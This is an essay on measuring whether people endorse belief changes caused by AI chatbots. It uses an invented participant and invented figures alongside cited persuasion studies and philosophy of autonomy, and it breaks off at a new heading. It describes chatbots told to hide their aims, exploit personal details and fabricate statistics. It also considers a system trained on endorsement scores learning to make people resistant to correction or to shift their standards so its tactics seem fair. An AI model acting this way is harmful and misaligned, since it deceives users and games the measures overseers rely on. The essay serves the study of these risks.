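# Keeping a belief while rejecting the method: separating two kinds of endorsement after AI persuasion

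## Two questions hidden in "do you endorse this change?"

Researchers now run many experiments to measure how much a conversation with an AI chatbot can change what a person thinks about a policy, a purchase or a medical choice. They often hide something from participants until the conversation ends, such as which side the chatbot was told to argue. After revealing it, they can ask whether the person endorses the change of mind. The answer can be about the belief the person now holds or about the way the chatbot brought it about.

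Carol, an invented participant, lives in a town whose council wants to start charging at two free car parks and spend the money on evening buses. She rates her support for the plan at 30 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), then discusses it with a chatbot for ten minutes. Early on, she mentions that her father no longer drives. After that, the chatbot writes mostly about buses, including how many would stop near the hospital and how ridership rose in towns with a similar charge. It doesn't mention that shopkeepers in one of those towns reported a fall in trade. Afterwards, Carol rates her support at 65. The researchers then tell her that they had instructed the chatbot to argue for the charge whatever she said, not to reveal that aim, and to choose the appeals most likely to persuade her. They ask her, "Are you happy with how your view changed?"

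If Carol says yes, she could mean that the charge now seems right to her or that the chatbot treated her fairly. "No" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose she thinks the charge is a good idea but resents the chatbot's use of her father. She might well choose a four on a seven-point scale, and a researcher would think she was lukewarm, though she holds two firm opinions.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to lead with the most compelling evidence and not to reveal that it aimed to persuade. One set of items measured participants' views on the policy, and another set measured their views on the campaign behind the chatbot, with statements such as "This is an acceptable campaign approach." Participants answered both sets before the debriefing, although about a third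 had read the chatbot's instructions before chatting.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) also used a blended question in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, then revealed the objective and asked how far the news had changed each person's opinion about "the agent and/or the information it provided". A high score could come from someone who now distrusts the agent but still accepts what it told them, or from someone who has rejected the advice. The researchers did repeat their questions about whether the advice was accurate, biased and helpful, which helps distinguish these cases, but they did not repeat the rating of the belief itself.

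### What the terms mean

*Debriefing* means telling participants after a study what the researchers did to them and why, including how the AI tried to influence them. Its content varies between studies. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants, used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants read that the AI may have used fabricated information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions and whose job was to rebut each false claim. They rated their belief again only after this conversation. This kind of debriefing gives participants new evidence about the subject as well as information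 about the method, so either could cause a fall in belief.

*Belief retention* means still holding the changed belief after debriefing, measured on the same scale as before. If Carol marks 65 again, she has retained her belief. *Belief endorsement* means that she knows how the belief arose and, on reflection, thinks she is right to hold it. *Method endorsement* means that she approves of how the AI influenced her, whatever she now believes.

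People can't approve or condemn a method they haven't noticed, so the question about the method has to wait until after the disclosure. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and a control chatbot for likeability and convincingness. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. The ratings don't fully support that conclusion, since a person could notice the influence and like the chatbot anyway. But a rating from someone who was unaware can only be about how the conversation felt.

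### Why keeping a belief is not yet endorsing it

Carol could answer 65 again after the debriefing without any thought. She might remember the number and re-enter it, dislike looking fickle, or want to finish the survey. Once she has come to see the charge as a bus scheme, she may go on seeing it that way until something makes her reconsider, and a paragraph of disclosure may not be enough. She could also keep the belief without endorsing it, saying, "I still feel the charge is right, but I wouldn't trust that feeling, given where it came from."

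The difficulty remains when researchers measure behaviour instead of opinion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people choose an eBook through a search engine or a chatbot, and some of the chatbots pushed sponsored titles. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. After learning which titles had sponsors, they faced the same choice again, and most of those who had kept the book kept it a second time. The researchers accurately describe these choices as "largely sustained". But a person can keep a book because she wants to read it and thinks she chose well, because it is worth more than a dollar regardless of how she came to choose it, or because a dollar is too little to make her reconsider. Only the first reason looks like endorsement, and the repeated choice does not show which reason she had.

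### The four combinations

If we ask separate yes-or-no questions about the belief and the method, people can answer in four ways. Carol is an example of one, *kept belief, rejected method*. She goes home, reads the council's own figures and decides that the charge is worth having, but she also thinks the chatbot should not have used her father to persuade her.

Her neighbour Des, a retired union negotiator, also came to support the charge, and the debriefing does not trouble him. He keeps the belief and approves of the method. He says that people who argue a case choose their best points, and that the ones he looked up were true.

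Anita runs a flower shop near one of the car parks. The chatbot won her over for about half an hour. She has no complaint about it, since it argued one side well, as a barrister would. Once she knew it had argued only one side, she asked other traders what they expected to lose, and their answers turned her against the charge. She is an example of *approved method, dropped belief*. The fourth person, a student, felt foolish when he read the debriefing. He went back to his original number and would like to see such chatbots banned.

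Carol and Anita each show a *dissociation* between belief endorsement and method endorsement. Carol thinks a bad procedure led her to a sound conclusion, while Anita thinks a fair procedure led her to a wrong one. Neither is confused. People make both kinds of judgement about court verdicts and job interviews without any sense of contradiction.

The following figures are invented. They describe 100 people who changed their minds during a conversation like Carol's and then went through a debriefing.

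| Invented figures | Approves the method | Rejects the method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the belief | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Drops the belief | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

"Keeps" here means that the person stands by the belief after thinking about it. The table leaves out anyone who still holds the belief but does not trust it. Someone who slides from 65 back to 50 must also be classified as either keeping the belief or not, so real data would need a cut-off.

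Thirty-five of the hundred show a dissociation, endorsing the belief or the method but not both. A researcher who asks only about the belief reports 70% endorsement, one who asks only about the method reports 55%, and one who requires both reports 45%. Which figure counts as the endorsement rate depends on the scoring rule used to turn the two answers into a verdict.

The totals alone are not enough to work out the 35. Suppose one study finds that 70 people in 100 keep the belief, and a separate study of similar people finds that 55 in 100 approve of the method. The overlap between the two groups could be anywhere from 25 people (70 + 55 − 100) to 55, so the number who keep the belief but reject the method could be anywhere from 15 to 45. To find the actual number, a study has to ask the same people both questions.

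Existing data come close to illustrating mixed answers. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Among the 584 people whose belief fell and whose comments the researchers coded, 15.1% criticized something the AI had written. Among the 474 whose belief held steady or rose, 11.2% mentioned something good about what it had written. Criticism was more common among people whose belief fell by 20 points or less (22%) than among those whose belief fell further (6%). These figures do not estimate how often the dissociations in the table occur, because the researchers asked the first group what had been persuasive and the second what had not, which invited one kind of answer from each. A person can also find an argument weak without thinking it an improper way to influence anyone.

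### Why researchers and developers want these ratings

Studies in this field usually measure how far a belief moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose current version covers studies up to October 2025, sorts their success measures into belief change, attitude change, behaviour, detection of the source or of misinformation, perceived effectiveness, and properties of the text. It has no category for whether people endorse the change once they know how it came about.

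That gap matters because the size of a change reveals little about its cause. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and is open about its aims, from manipulation, which bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. They also separate *process harm*, which comes from the manner of influence itself, from *outcome harm*, which comes from what the influence leads to. Their measure of belief change does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation, so they call it "persuasive efficacy". In their public-policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it was only given a side to argue. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's beliefs they changed.

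Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result using a different method in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people get advice from chatbots, some of which had hidden incentives, and then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation. The scores did not track how far each person's belief had shifted.

Asking people whether they endorse a change is one way to learn what measuring belief change misses. Their answers also matter to developers, who may use them to judge a system before release or to train it. Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can accidentally reward agreeable and sycophantic replies. A score that blends the two kinds of endorsement could do something similar. If "yes" may mean only "I like where I ended up", training on it rewards any method that leaves people content with their conclusions.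 The risk is worse if developers collect the score before telling people what tactics the system used, because a system that hides its tactics well would not score lower for using them.

### Four methods a person might be judging

"The way the AI influenced you" covers very different kinds of behavior, and people may reasonably approve of some and not others. Four methods need to be considered separately.

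A chatbot using *accurate but selected facts* writes only true statements and leaves out what would count against its side. Carol mostly encountered this method, which is the hardest to classify. The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count as manipulative do not include one-sidedness, and even the on-screen information cards that their comparison group read favoured one option. Yet their definition of rational persuasion requires transparent aims, which a chatbot told to hide its purpose does not have. In practice, some of the claims may also be inaccurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their fact-heavy prompt from an earlier British study, in which a fact-check rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under that kind of prompt, against 78% under others.

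*Fabricated facts* are claims that the system makes up to support its case. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told AI debaters to invent plausible statistics, and the debaters shifted more opinions than standard human arguments did. A participant who learns of this has grounds to object to the method, and she has also lost some of her reasons for what she now believes.

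*Flattery or pressure* works on how a person feels about herself or her situation. The DeepMind list includes guilt, fear, conformity and false urgency. The claims can be true, as when a chatbot dwells on a real danger because the person frightens easily.

*Hidden sponsorship* concerns who benefits from the persuasion. In the eBook experiments, Salvi and colleagues randomly chose a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. A reader steered to one may have lost nothing and still object that the chatbot was set up to benefit someone else.

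A single conversation can combine several of these, and any of them can be tailored to the person. Carol's chatbot said only true things, but it chose the ones likely to sway a woman worried about her father, which is close to pressure. If she tells the researchers that she rejects the method, they still need to find out whether she objects to the omissions, the secrecy or the use of her worry about her father.

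## Which combinations should count as endorsement

Carol supports the parking charge but condemns the way the chatbot persuaded her to support it. A researcher can't settle whether to record this as endorsement by collecting more data, because the answer depends on what makes an attitude a person's own. Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that, roughly, an autonomous person acts on motives that are her own rather than ones produced by manipulation. Philosophers disagree about how much an attitude's history affects whether it is a person's own, and that disagreement matters here because Carol accepts her attitude but rejects its history.

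Most of their work concerns desires and values. *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) left open whether John Christman's account of autonomy applied to beliefs. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he called his focus on desires too narrow and hoped the model would cover values, character traits and other mental states. Carol's support for the charge mixes a forecast about buses with a view of what the town owes people who can't drive, so the theories fit it reasonably well. But she could own her belief in every sense these philosophers care about and still be wrong about the buses. Whether a bad method is evidence that she is wrong is a separate question.

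### How much an attitude's history matters

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. Frankfurt calls the craving a first-order desire. If she wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has what he calls a second-order volition. His unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that the craving did not move him. His "wanton" acts on whichever desire is strongest and has no view about which it should be. For Frankfurt, a person's will is free when she acts on the desire she wants to act on.

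Carol passes this test easily. She supports the charge, and on reflection she is content to let that view decide how she votes. The test doesn't consider her opinion of the chatbot. Frankfurt wrote in 1975 that how a person came to identify with his motives is irrelevant to whether he acts freely. A line from his 1971 essay, quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, is in tension with that. It says a person can feel the lack of a free will when he notices that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Carol may feel something similar, since she is glad to hold the view and knows that someone else arranged for her to hold it.

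Gerald Dworkin saw that outside influence could produce a person's approval of his own motives. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) requires that, to be autonomous, a person reflect critically on what motivates him and identify with it, in a way that meets procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes Dworkin's term for this requirement, "procedural independence". It rules out influences, such as hypnosis, that make the identification "in some way alien to the individual".

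The constraint applies to Carol's reflection, so a researcher would need to know when and where she did it. If she made up her mind at home with the council's figures, the chatbot did not influence her reflection and she passes. If she decided during the chat, when the chatbot asked whether the charge didn't feel right given her father's situation, the chatbot also shaped how she reflected on its influence. She might give the same rating on a questionnaire in both cases. Vice argues that even someone who meets both of Dworkin's conditions may not be autonomous.

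Christman's 1991 account focuses on how the attitude developed rather than on the reflection. Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

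In Carol's case, a running commentary beside the chat window would have told her that the chatbot was talking about hospital stops because she had mentioned her father, and that it was leaving out the shopkeepers. Her belief meets the 1991 conditions if she would have been annoyed but read on. It doesn't if she would have closed the window, however firmly she holds the belief today. We can't tell which she would have done from her answer to a debriefing question, because people can disapprove of a technique without resisting it.

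Christman later moved the test away from the process. In his 2005 chapter, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he writes that what matters is the person's relation to a trait given its origin, not her attitude to the origin. She lacks autonomy with respect to the trait if learning its history would alienate her from it. To be alienated, she must feel the trait as an outside force that no longer fully motivates her, and want to reject it and resist its effects. In the 2009 version, which Quante quotes in *Autonomous by default* (2012), the test is whether she would feel and judge, after sustained reflection on the trait's history, that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

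This revision can reverse the verdict on Carol. If she would have closed the window, she fails the 1991 version, but she passes the 2009 version if she can look back on the whole episode and still not want to be rid of her support for the charge. A researcher who cites "Christman's account" to justify a scoring rule therefore has to say which version they mean.

Quante thinks the later test is too easy to pass. He points out that Christman switches between alienation and *deep* alienation, and that only the deep kind seems to rule out autonomy. Someone who kept supporting the charge despite persistent unease would therefore pass. Quante would rather treat autonomy as the default until someone raises a good challenge. A debriefing could be such a challenge, and Carol's evening with the council's figures could be her reply.

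Alfred Mele raises a harder problem for any test that relies on present approval. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because over many years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as able but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. When Beth considers her new values, she approves of them completely. Her approval is as sincere as Ann's, but it comes from the values the brainwashers installed. Mele concludes that the values are not Beth's own in the way they are Ann's, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and control what she values and left her practically unable to give up the new values.

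Of the people in Carol's town, Des looks most like Beth. He is the retired negotiator who kept the belief and approved of the method. Nothing in his story suggests that the chatbot tampered with his standards, since he checked the facts and has spent a career around one-sided argument. But if a questionnaire recorded only his two approvals, we could not tell him apart from someone whose standards the chatbot had changed. Carol's complaint at least shows that she can still criticize what happened to her.

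These theories barely apply to Anita, the florist who approved of the method but dropped the belief. They concern a person's relation to an attitude she has, and Anita no longer supports the charge. They could apply to her current opposition, but she formed that by talking to other traders, not through the chatbot.

### The case for counting a kept belief when the person rejects the method

People often regard a conviction as their own even though they condemn the upbringing that gave it to them. Christman says he might think his own upbringing too restrictive and still accept how he turned out. Similarly, a woman whose parents harshly punished every lie might think the punishments were cruel and raise her own children differently, but still be glad that she is honest. Nobody would say that her honesty isn't really hers.

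If people had to approve of what caused a conviction before it could count as their own, many of their convictions would not count. Nobody chooses their first language, their parents' religion or the newspaper their parents read. Christman wrote in 1991 that no one is self-made in the sense of having a fully formed will that comes out of nowhere. So if people own any of their values, they must be able to own some whose origins they would not have chosen.

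Such a rule would also discourage honest criticism. Suppose Carol wants the council to take her support for the charge seriously and learns that it will disregard anyone who objects to the chatbot. She would then have a reason to keep her objection to herself.

A belief can also become Carol's own after the conversation. Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, describes a common view that a desire is autonomous only if it had proper origins, and discusses an alternative from Mikhail Valdman. If later events can count as well as origins, then Carol's reading of the council's figures matters. She had acquired the belief in a bad way, but she then examined it without the chatbot and found her own reasons to keep it.

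### The case against

Christman's upbringing example has a limit. He accepts how he turned out *because* his upbringing was not so restrictive that he wants to disown the result. He also describes a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If that discovery would make her disavow the cause, her autonomy is in doubt.

Her captors may have conditioned her so thoroughly that hearing the whole story doesn't trouble her. In a 1991 note on a similar view that the philosopher Robert Young had defended, Christman observed that fierce conditioning can control what a person identifies with even after she learns its source. His accounts therefore exclude reflection that operates under distorting influences. Applying these accounts depends largely on deciding which influences distort, and a chatbot that chooses its appeals to suit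 the listener is a difficult case.

The comparison with upbringing is also weaker than it looks. An adult who endorses a childhood value has usually had decades to test it against other people and other ways of living, while a participant in an experiment may have had a few minutes to consider a paragraph of disclosure. Parents can't avoid shaping a child's values, but nobody needed to have a chatbot conceal its aim from Carol. Carol had also already put her support at 30, presumably for reasons, and the chatbot tried to change that judgement, whereas a child learning a first language has no earlier language for the parents to override.

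If an operator can cite the beliefs people kept as proof that they endorsed being influenced, every successful persuasion also helps justify the method used. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, make the general point that a preference can meet all of a person's own standards for her preferences and still have been formed in the wrong way.

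These objections seem weaker when Carol's answer is used to decide whether the belief is hers, provided that she had a real chance to examine it away from the chatbot. Her keeping the belief does not help the operator show that the chatbot treated her acceptably, because she has already said that it did not.

### An approved method with no belief left

Carol still has a change of mind for someone to ask about, while Anita's lasted only about half an hour. Their cases are therefore not mirror images, even though each of them approves of one thing and rejects the other. When Anita says that the chatbot argued fairly, she endorses a way of arguing. She can't also endorse her move towards supporting the charge, because she has taken it back.

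Anita could still have something to endorse or reject after her reversal in two cases. First, she might not have gone all the way back. If she started at 40, rose to 70 and settled at 50, ten points of the change remain, and she can stand by them or not. Second, she might have acted while she was persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to make a commitment in principle and then a monetary one before the debriefing. If Anita had given money to a campaign for the charge during her half-hour of support, her later reversal would not have undone the donation, and a researcher could ask whether she stands by it.

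Her answer is still useful evidence about the method. She could check what she had heard and reverse her view, which is roughly what someone would hope to see after fair persuasion. Counting her as a failure of the method because the belief didn't last would be a mistake, and so would reporting that she endorsed the change.

### Judged by the person, but at what time?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the *nudge*, a way of arranging options that steers people without forbidding anything. They proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Applied to debriefings, this standard seems to mean that the researcher can simply ask the person and accept the answer.

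The difficulty is that persuasion changes the person who is asked to judge it. On the morning of the conversation, Carol would have said that the charge was probably a bad idea and that a chatbot which talked her into it would not be helping her. By the evening she is pleased. Sunstein acknowledged in 2018 that where a nudge shapes people's later preferences, the standard may not give a single answer. The economist Robert Sugden has objected, on different grounds, that advocates of nudging tend to rely on the preferences they suppose people would have if they reasoned well, rather than on judgements people have actually made. A debriefing partly answers Sugden's objection because it collects real people's judgements, but it does not resolve the conflict between Carol's morning and evening views.

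Sunstein also considers more than the person's verdict on the result. Franklin and colleagues cite his later argument for a right not to be manipulated, and his view that an influence is manipulative when it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also cite an earlier restriction from Thaler and Sunstein, that guidance should help people pursue their existing goals, not replace them. Carol's chatbot is hard to place under that restriction. She already wanted her father to be able to get around, so in a sense it served her own goal, but it also made that goal crowd out whatever else had kept her at 30.

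### Harm that remains when the outcome is good

A person may be satisfied with the belief she ended up with and still object to how she was persuaded. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical basis for that objection. It notes that, on many accounts, some of the harm in manipulation lies in the process itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. The paper treats this as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning one that always counts against an action even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it.

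Process harm and outcome harm can each occur alone. Carol may have suffered process harm and still come away with a sound belief. El-Sayed and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which someone follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The persuasion was rational, but the result was harmful because the person lacked a relevant fact. Rational persuasion could also have led Anita to support the charge with harmful results if she had never thought to ask the other traders.

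Akbulut and colleagues built this separation into their experiments, using the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict these changes, so developers cannot rely on counting cues in a model's transcripts to estimate its effects on people before release. They also note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A person like Carol, who is content with her new belief, would find it hard to show such harm.

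A person can suffer either of these harms while giving the corresponding endorsement. On this account, process harm doesn't depend on whether the person minds. The brainwashers wronged Beth even though she approves of everything. Outcome harm can also happen to someone who stands by a belief that is costing her money. A researcher can still use ratings of the method to spot possible process harm, especially where the person noticed something that a list of cues would miss, but a high rating doesn't rule it out.

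### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022) draw a similar distinction in engineering, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Recommender systems learn what people like and often change it in the process. Some earlier proposals tried to remove a system's incentive to change people, or to penalize unnatural changes. Ashton and Franklin object that some people welcome having their tastes changed, and that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. To do that, a system would have to know people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences.

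A simple example is a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes she didn't. Similarly, someone in a debriefing may still feel that the charge is right and wish she didn't. In the reverse case, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would benefit from a system that gave him the taste.

*Preference-change preferences* are preferences about how one's preferences change. A man might be delighted to acquire a taste for mushrooms by cooking with friends but furious to acquire it through subliminal advertising, even though his meta-preference about liking mushrooms is the same in both cases. Belief endorsement is therefore closest to a meta-preference, and method endorsement to a preference-change preference, though a belief, unlike a taste, also has to fit the evidence.

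Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone, much as a film classification warns viewers. For persuasion, this would mean telling Carol before the chat that the system will argue for the charge and may use what she says about herself, then asking whether she agrees to that. She would then answer as the person she was at 30. But people may not be able to predict how an appeal will feel.

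A researcher also can't bypass people's own preferences by appealing to what they would think under ideal conditions, which theorists usually describe as full information, calm, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that wanting to be judged by one's calmest self is itself a meta-preference, and some people don't share it. Carol might say that her worry about her father showed her what mattered, and that she had been ignoring it when she was calmer. Another participant who read identical sentences from the chatbot might say the same worry clouded her judgement.

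### What each scoring rule counts and rewards

In the invented table of a hundred people, the belief-only figure of 70% includes the 25 who answered like Carol. The method-only figure of 55% excludes them but includes the 10 who answered like Anita. Requiring both kinds of endorsement excludes both groups and lowers the figure to 45%.

The belief-only rule suits a researcher who wants to know which opinions people will defend once they know the whole story, or a council that wants to know whether support for the charge is likely to last. The method-only rule suits questions about conduct, such as whether a company should allow its chatbot to use personal details in an argument. Anita's approval counts under this rule, because her view of the chatbot still matters after she changes her mind about parking. Requiring both suits a developer who wants to claim publicly that people endorse the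 system's influence on them, because overstating endorsement would be worse than understating it. Reporting two separate results suits most research, as long as researchers also give the counts for all four combinations.

The choice of rule matters more when developers train on the score, because training strengthens whatever raises it. The figures below, also invented, start from the same hundred people and change one thing at a time.

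| What changes | Belief only | Method only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 people who had dropped the belief now keep it, and still reject the method | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 people who had rejected the method now approve of it, and still drop the belief | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| 15 people who keep the belief stop rejecting the method, because the AI has changed their standards | 70% | 70% | 60% |

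Under the belief-only rule, a system would learn to produce lasting effects by any means available, including making people resistant to anything that might later change their minds. The chatbot could have told Anita that traders always exaggerate their losses, and she might then have discounted what the other traders told her. She would have kept the belief, and the score would have gone up because she had become harder to correct.

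A system trained under the method-only rule would learn to be agreeable. It might ask permission, praise good questions and admit small uncertainties. Some of this would be an improvement. But the system would score just as well if everyone soon dropped the belief, and the rule would not penalize it for persuading people of something false in a way they found pleasant.

Counting a case as endorsement only when the person keeps the belief and accepts the method removes each of these easy gains, as the unchanged 45% in two rows of the table shows. Reporting the two results separately doesn't avoid the choice, because training normally needs a single number and someone has to combine them. With equal weights, a system that gained ten kept beliefs and lost ten approvals of its method would score the same as before.

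All these percentages are shares of the people who changed their minds, so they don't show how many people a system persuaded. Suppose two systems each talk to 200 people. The first changes 100 people's minds and gets both endorsements from 45 of them, while the second changes 20 and gets both from 18. The second system has twice the rate of joint endorsement, 90% against 45%. The first has the higher count, but it also leaves 55 people who withheld at least one endorsement, compared with two for the second. Rewarding the count encourages developers to build more persuasive systems, while rewarding the rate encourages them to select people who are easy to satisfy.

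### When the AI changes the person's standards

The last row of the table shows how requiring people to endorse both the belief and the method can fail. Nobody's belief has changed, and the chatbot has treated people exactly as before, but it has persuaded fifteen of them that its methods are fine. It might have told them a few conversations earlier that every good listener uses what people tell her, or that only naive people expect an argument to be balanced. The joint score rises from 45% to 60%, more than in any other row.

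Ashton and Franklin saw this risk in their own proposal. A recommender that respected people's meta-preferences could change those meta-preferences so that its other changes to people's preferences counted as legitimate. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a system could shift them. The experiments in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which used a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements, give some reason for concern, since a standard for fair persuasion is partly a moral judgement.

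Also asking Carol whether she approves of how her standards for persuasion came about does not solve the problem, because the AI may have influenced that answer too. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun 1999) argues that appealing to higher levels of desire never guarantees autonomy, because indoctrination can reach those levels as well. Christman proposes excluding reflection under distorting factors, which his 2005 chapter describes as factors that guarantee a particular result, such as torture, drugs or a severely limited education. A chatbot that persuades fifteen people in a hundred does not guarantee that result for any one of them, so it could raise its score substantially without doing anything that meets this description.

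It would help to take the standards from people the system has not yet influenced. Researchers could ask Carol, before she uses the chatbot, whether it would be acceptable for one to use what she says about her family. They could also describe the method to people who have never used the system and ask whether they find it acceptable. However, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so asking Carol in advance might create the standard it was meant to record.

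Her standards might also change for good reasons. She could learn how barristers work and decide that one-sided argument is less sinister than she had thought. Christman argued in 1991 that for any strange way of forming choices, one can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. Holding everyone to the standards they had before the conversation would therefore treat some learning as corruption.

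Kanwal and Tran ask that changes in people's values be both reflectively endorsed and bounded against manipulation. Training could work the same way. A developer can forbid invented statistics and false urgency, however people rate them afterwards, and use the ratings only to choose among the remaining methods.

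## When a bad method is a reason to drop the belief

Even if Carol's support for the parking charge is her own, she may have reason to doubt it if she thinks the chatbot argued improperly. Whether she does depends on what she thinks was wrong with the method, because only some faults make a conclusion less likely to be true.

### Where a belief came from

Logic teachers warn students against the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a belief by its origin instead of the evidence for it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses an attack on smoking bans on the grounds that Nazi Germany had one. The attack fails because the overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on what the Nazis did. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) describes a politician who takes a position on gun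 control only because a study shows that she would lose her seat otherwise. Her motive doesn't show that the position is wrong.

But where a belief came from sometimes does matter. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a forum post, points out that people trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches for moves, although they can't check the search themselves. Carol relied on the chatbot in much the same way. She couldn't survey every town with a similar charge herself, so how the chatbot chose its examples affects how much they should count.

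Klement adds that an unreliable source rarely shows a belief to be false. A magic eight-ball answers yes-or-no questions correctly about half the time, so someone who learns that her belief came from one loses her support for it but gains no reason to believe the opposite. The source would give her such a reason only if it were "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than right. A participant who started at 30, rose to 65 and fell to 10 after the debriefing would need a reason of that kind, or new evidence against the charge, to justify ending at 10.

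### Defeaters

In epistemology, a *defeater* is information that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. *Truth, Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief*, a textbook chapter, describes two kinds. Suppose you think a friend is in the library because you saw her walk in. If she calls you on video from a beach five miles away, you have a *rebutting* defeater, which is evidence that your belief is false. An *undercutting* defeater shows only that your reason no longer supports the belief. For example, you might learn that your friend has a twin who studies there, though your friend could still be inside.

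Anita got a rebutting defeater when the other traders told her what they expected to lose, while Carol got an undercutting one when she learned that the chatbot would have argued for the charge whatever the facts were.

Philosophers also use "defeater" for facts that a person hasn't learned. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at a real one. His belief that he sees a barn is true and reasonable, but many philosophers would deny that he knows it, because he would have believed the same of a copy. If the evening buses are in fact full, Carol was in a similar position before the debriefing. Nobody could blame her for believing the chatbot, but she was lucky that it was arguing for something true. Once the researchers tell her how it worked, she has a defeater that she can't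 reasonably ignore.

Defeaters can also be misleading. In the encyclopedia's example, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and then Tom's mother claims that Tom was abroad and his identical twin was in the library. She is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. Debriefings can be misleading in a similar way. In the conspiracy experiments, a participant whose AI had invented nothing would still have been right to lower her confidence when she read that it *might* have fabricated information. She would also have been right to raise her confidence again if she later checked the transcript and found every claim accurate.

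### Having good grounds and relying on them

When Carol reads the council's figures at home, she acquires good grounds for supporting the charge, but she may not support it *because* of them. The link she might lack is the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, imagines two students with equally excellent marks who both expect an A. One expects it because of her marks and the other because he hopes for it. He has all the evidence she has, but her belief seems better.

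Carol could resemble the hopeful student. She might find the figures reassuring but support the charge because she keeps picturing her father at a bus stop. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account that suggests how to tell whether her belief rests on the figures. On this account, it does if she would revise or abandon it on losing them. If the council withdrew the figures and her support didn't change, it wasn't based on them.

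Other theories give different answers. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes causal theories, which require a reason to cause the belief in an appropriate way. Carol read the figures after she had changed her mind, so the figures can meet that condition only if sustaining a belief counts as causing it.

Undercutting may also depend on what people think their beliefs rest on. *Undercutting Defeat* examines Scott Sturgeon's claim that a belief is undercut only in combination with a further belief about what it rests on. It concludes that he is wrong about beliefs inferred from other beliefs, but right that the standard account has trouble with beliefs that aren't. If Sturgeon is right about cases like Carol's, the debriefing gives her no reason to reconsider as long as she thinks the chatbot had nothing to do with her view. This would hold even if she were mistaken,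 and people are often wrong about what persuaded them.

### "You just believe that because..."

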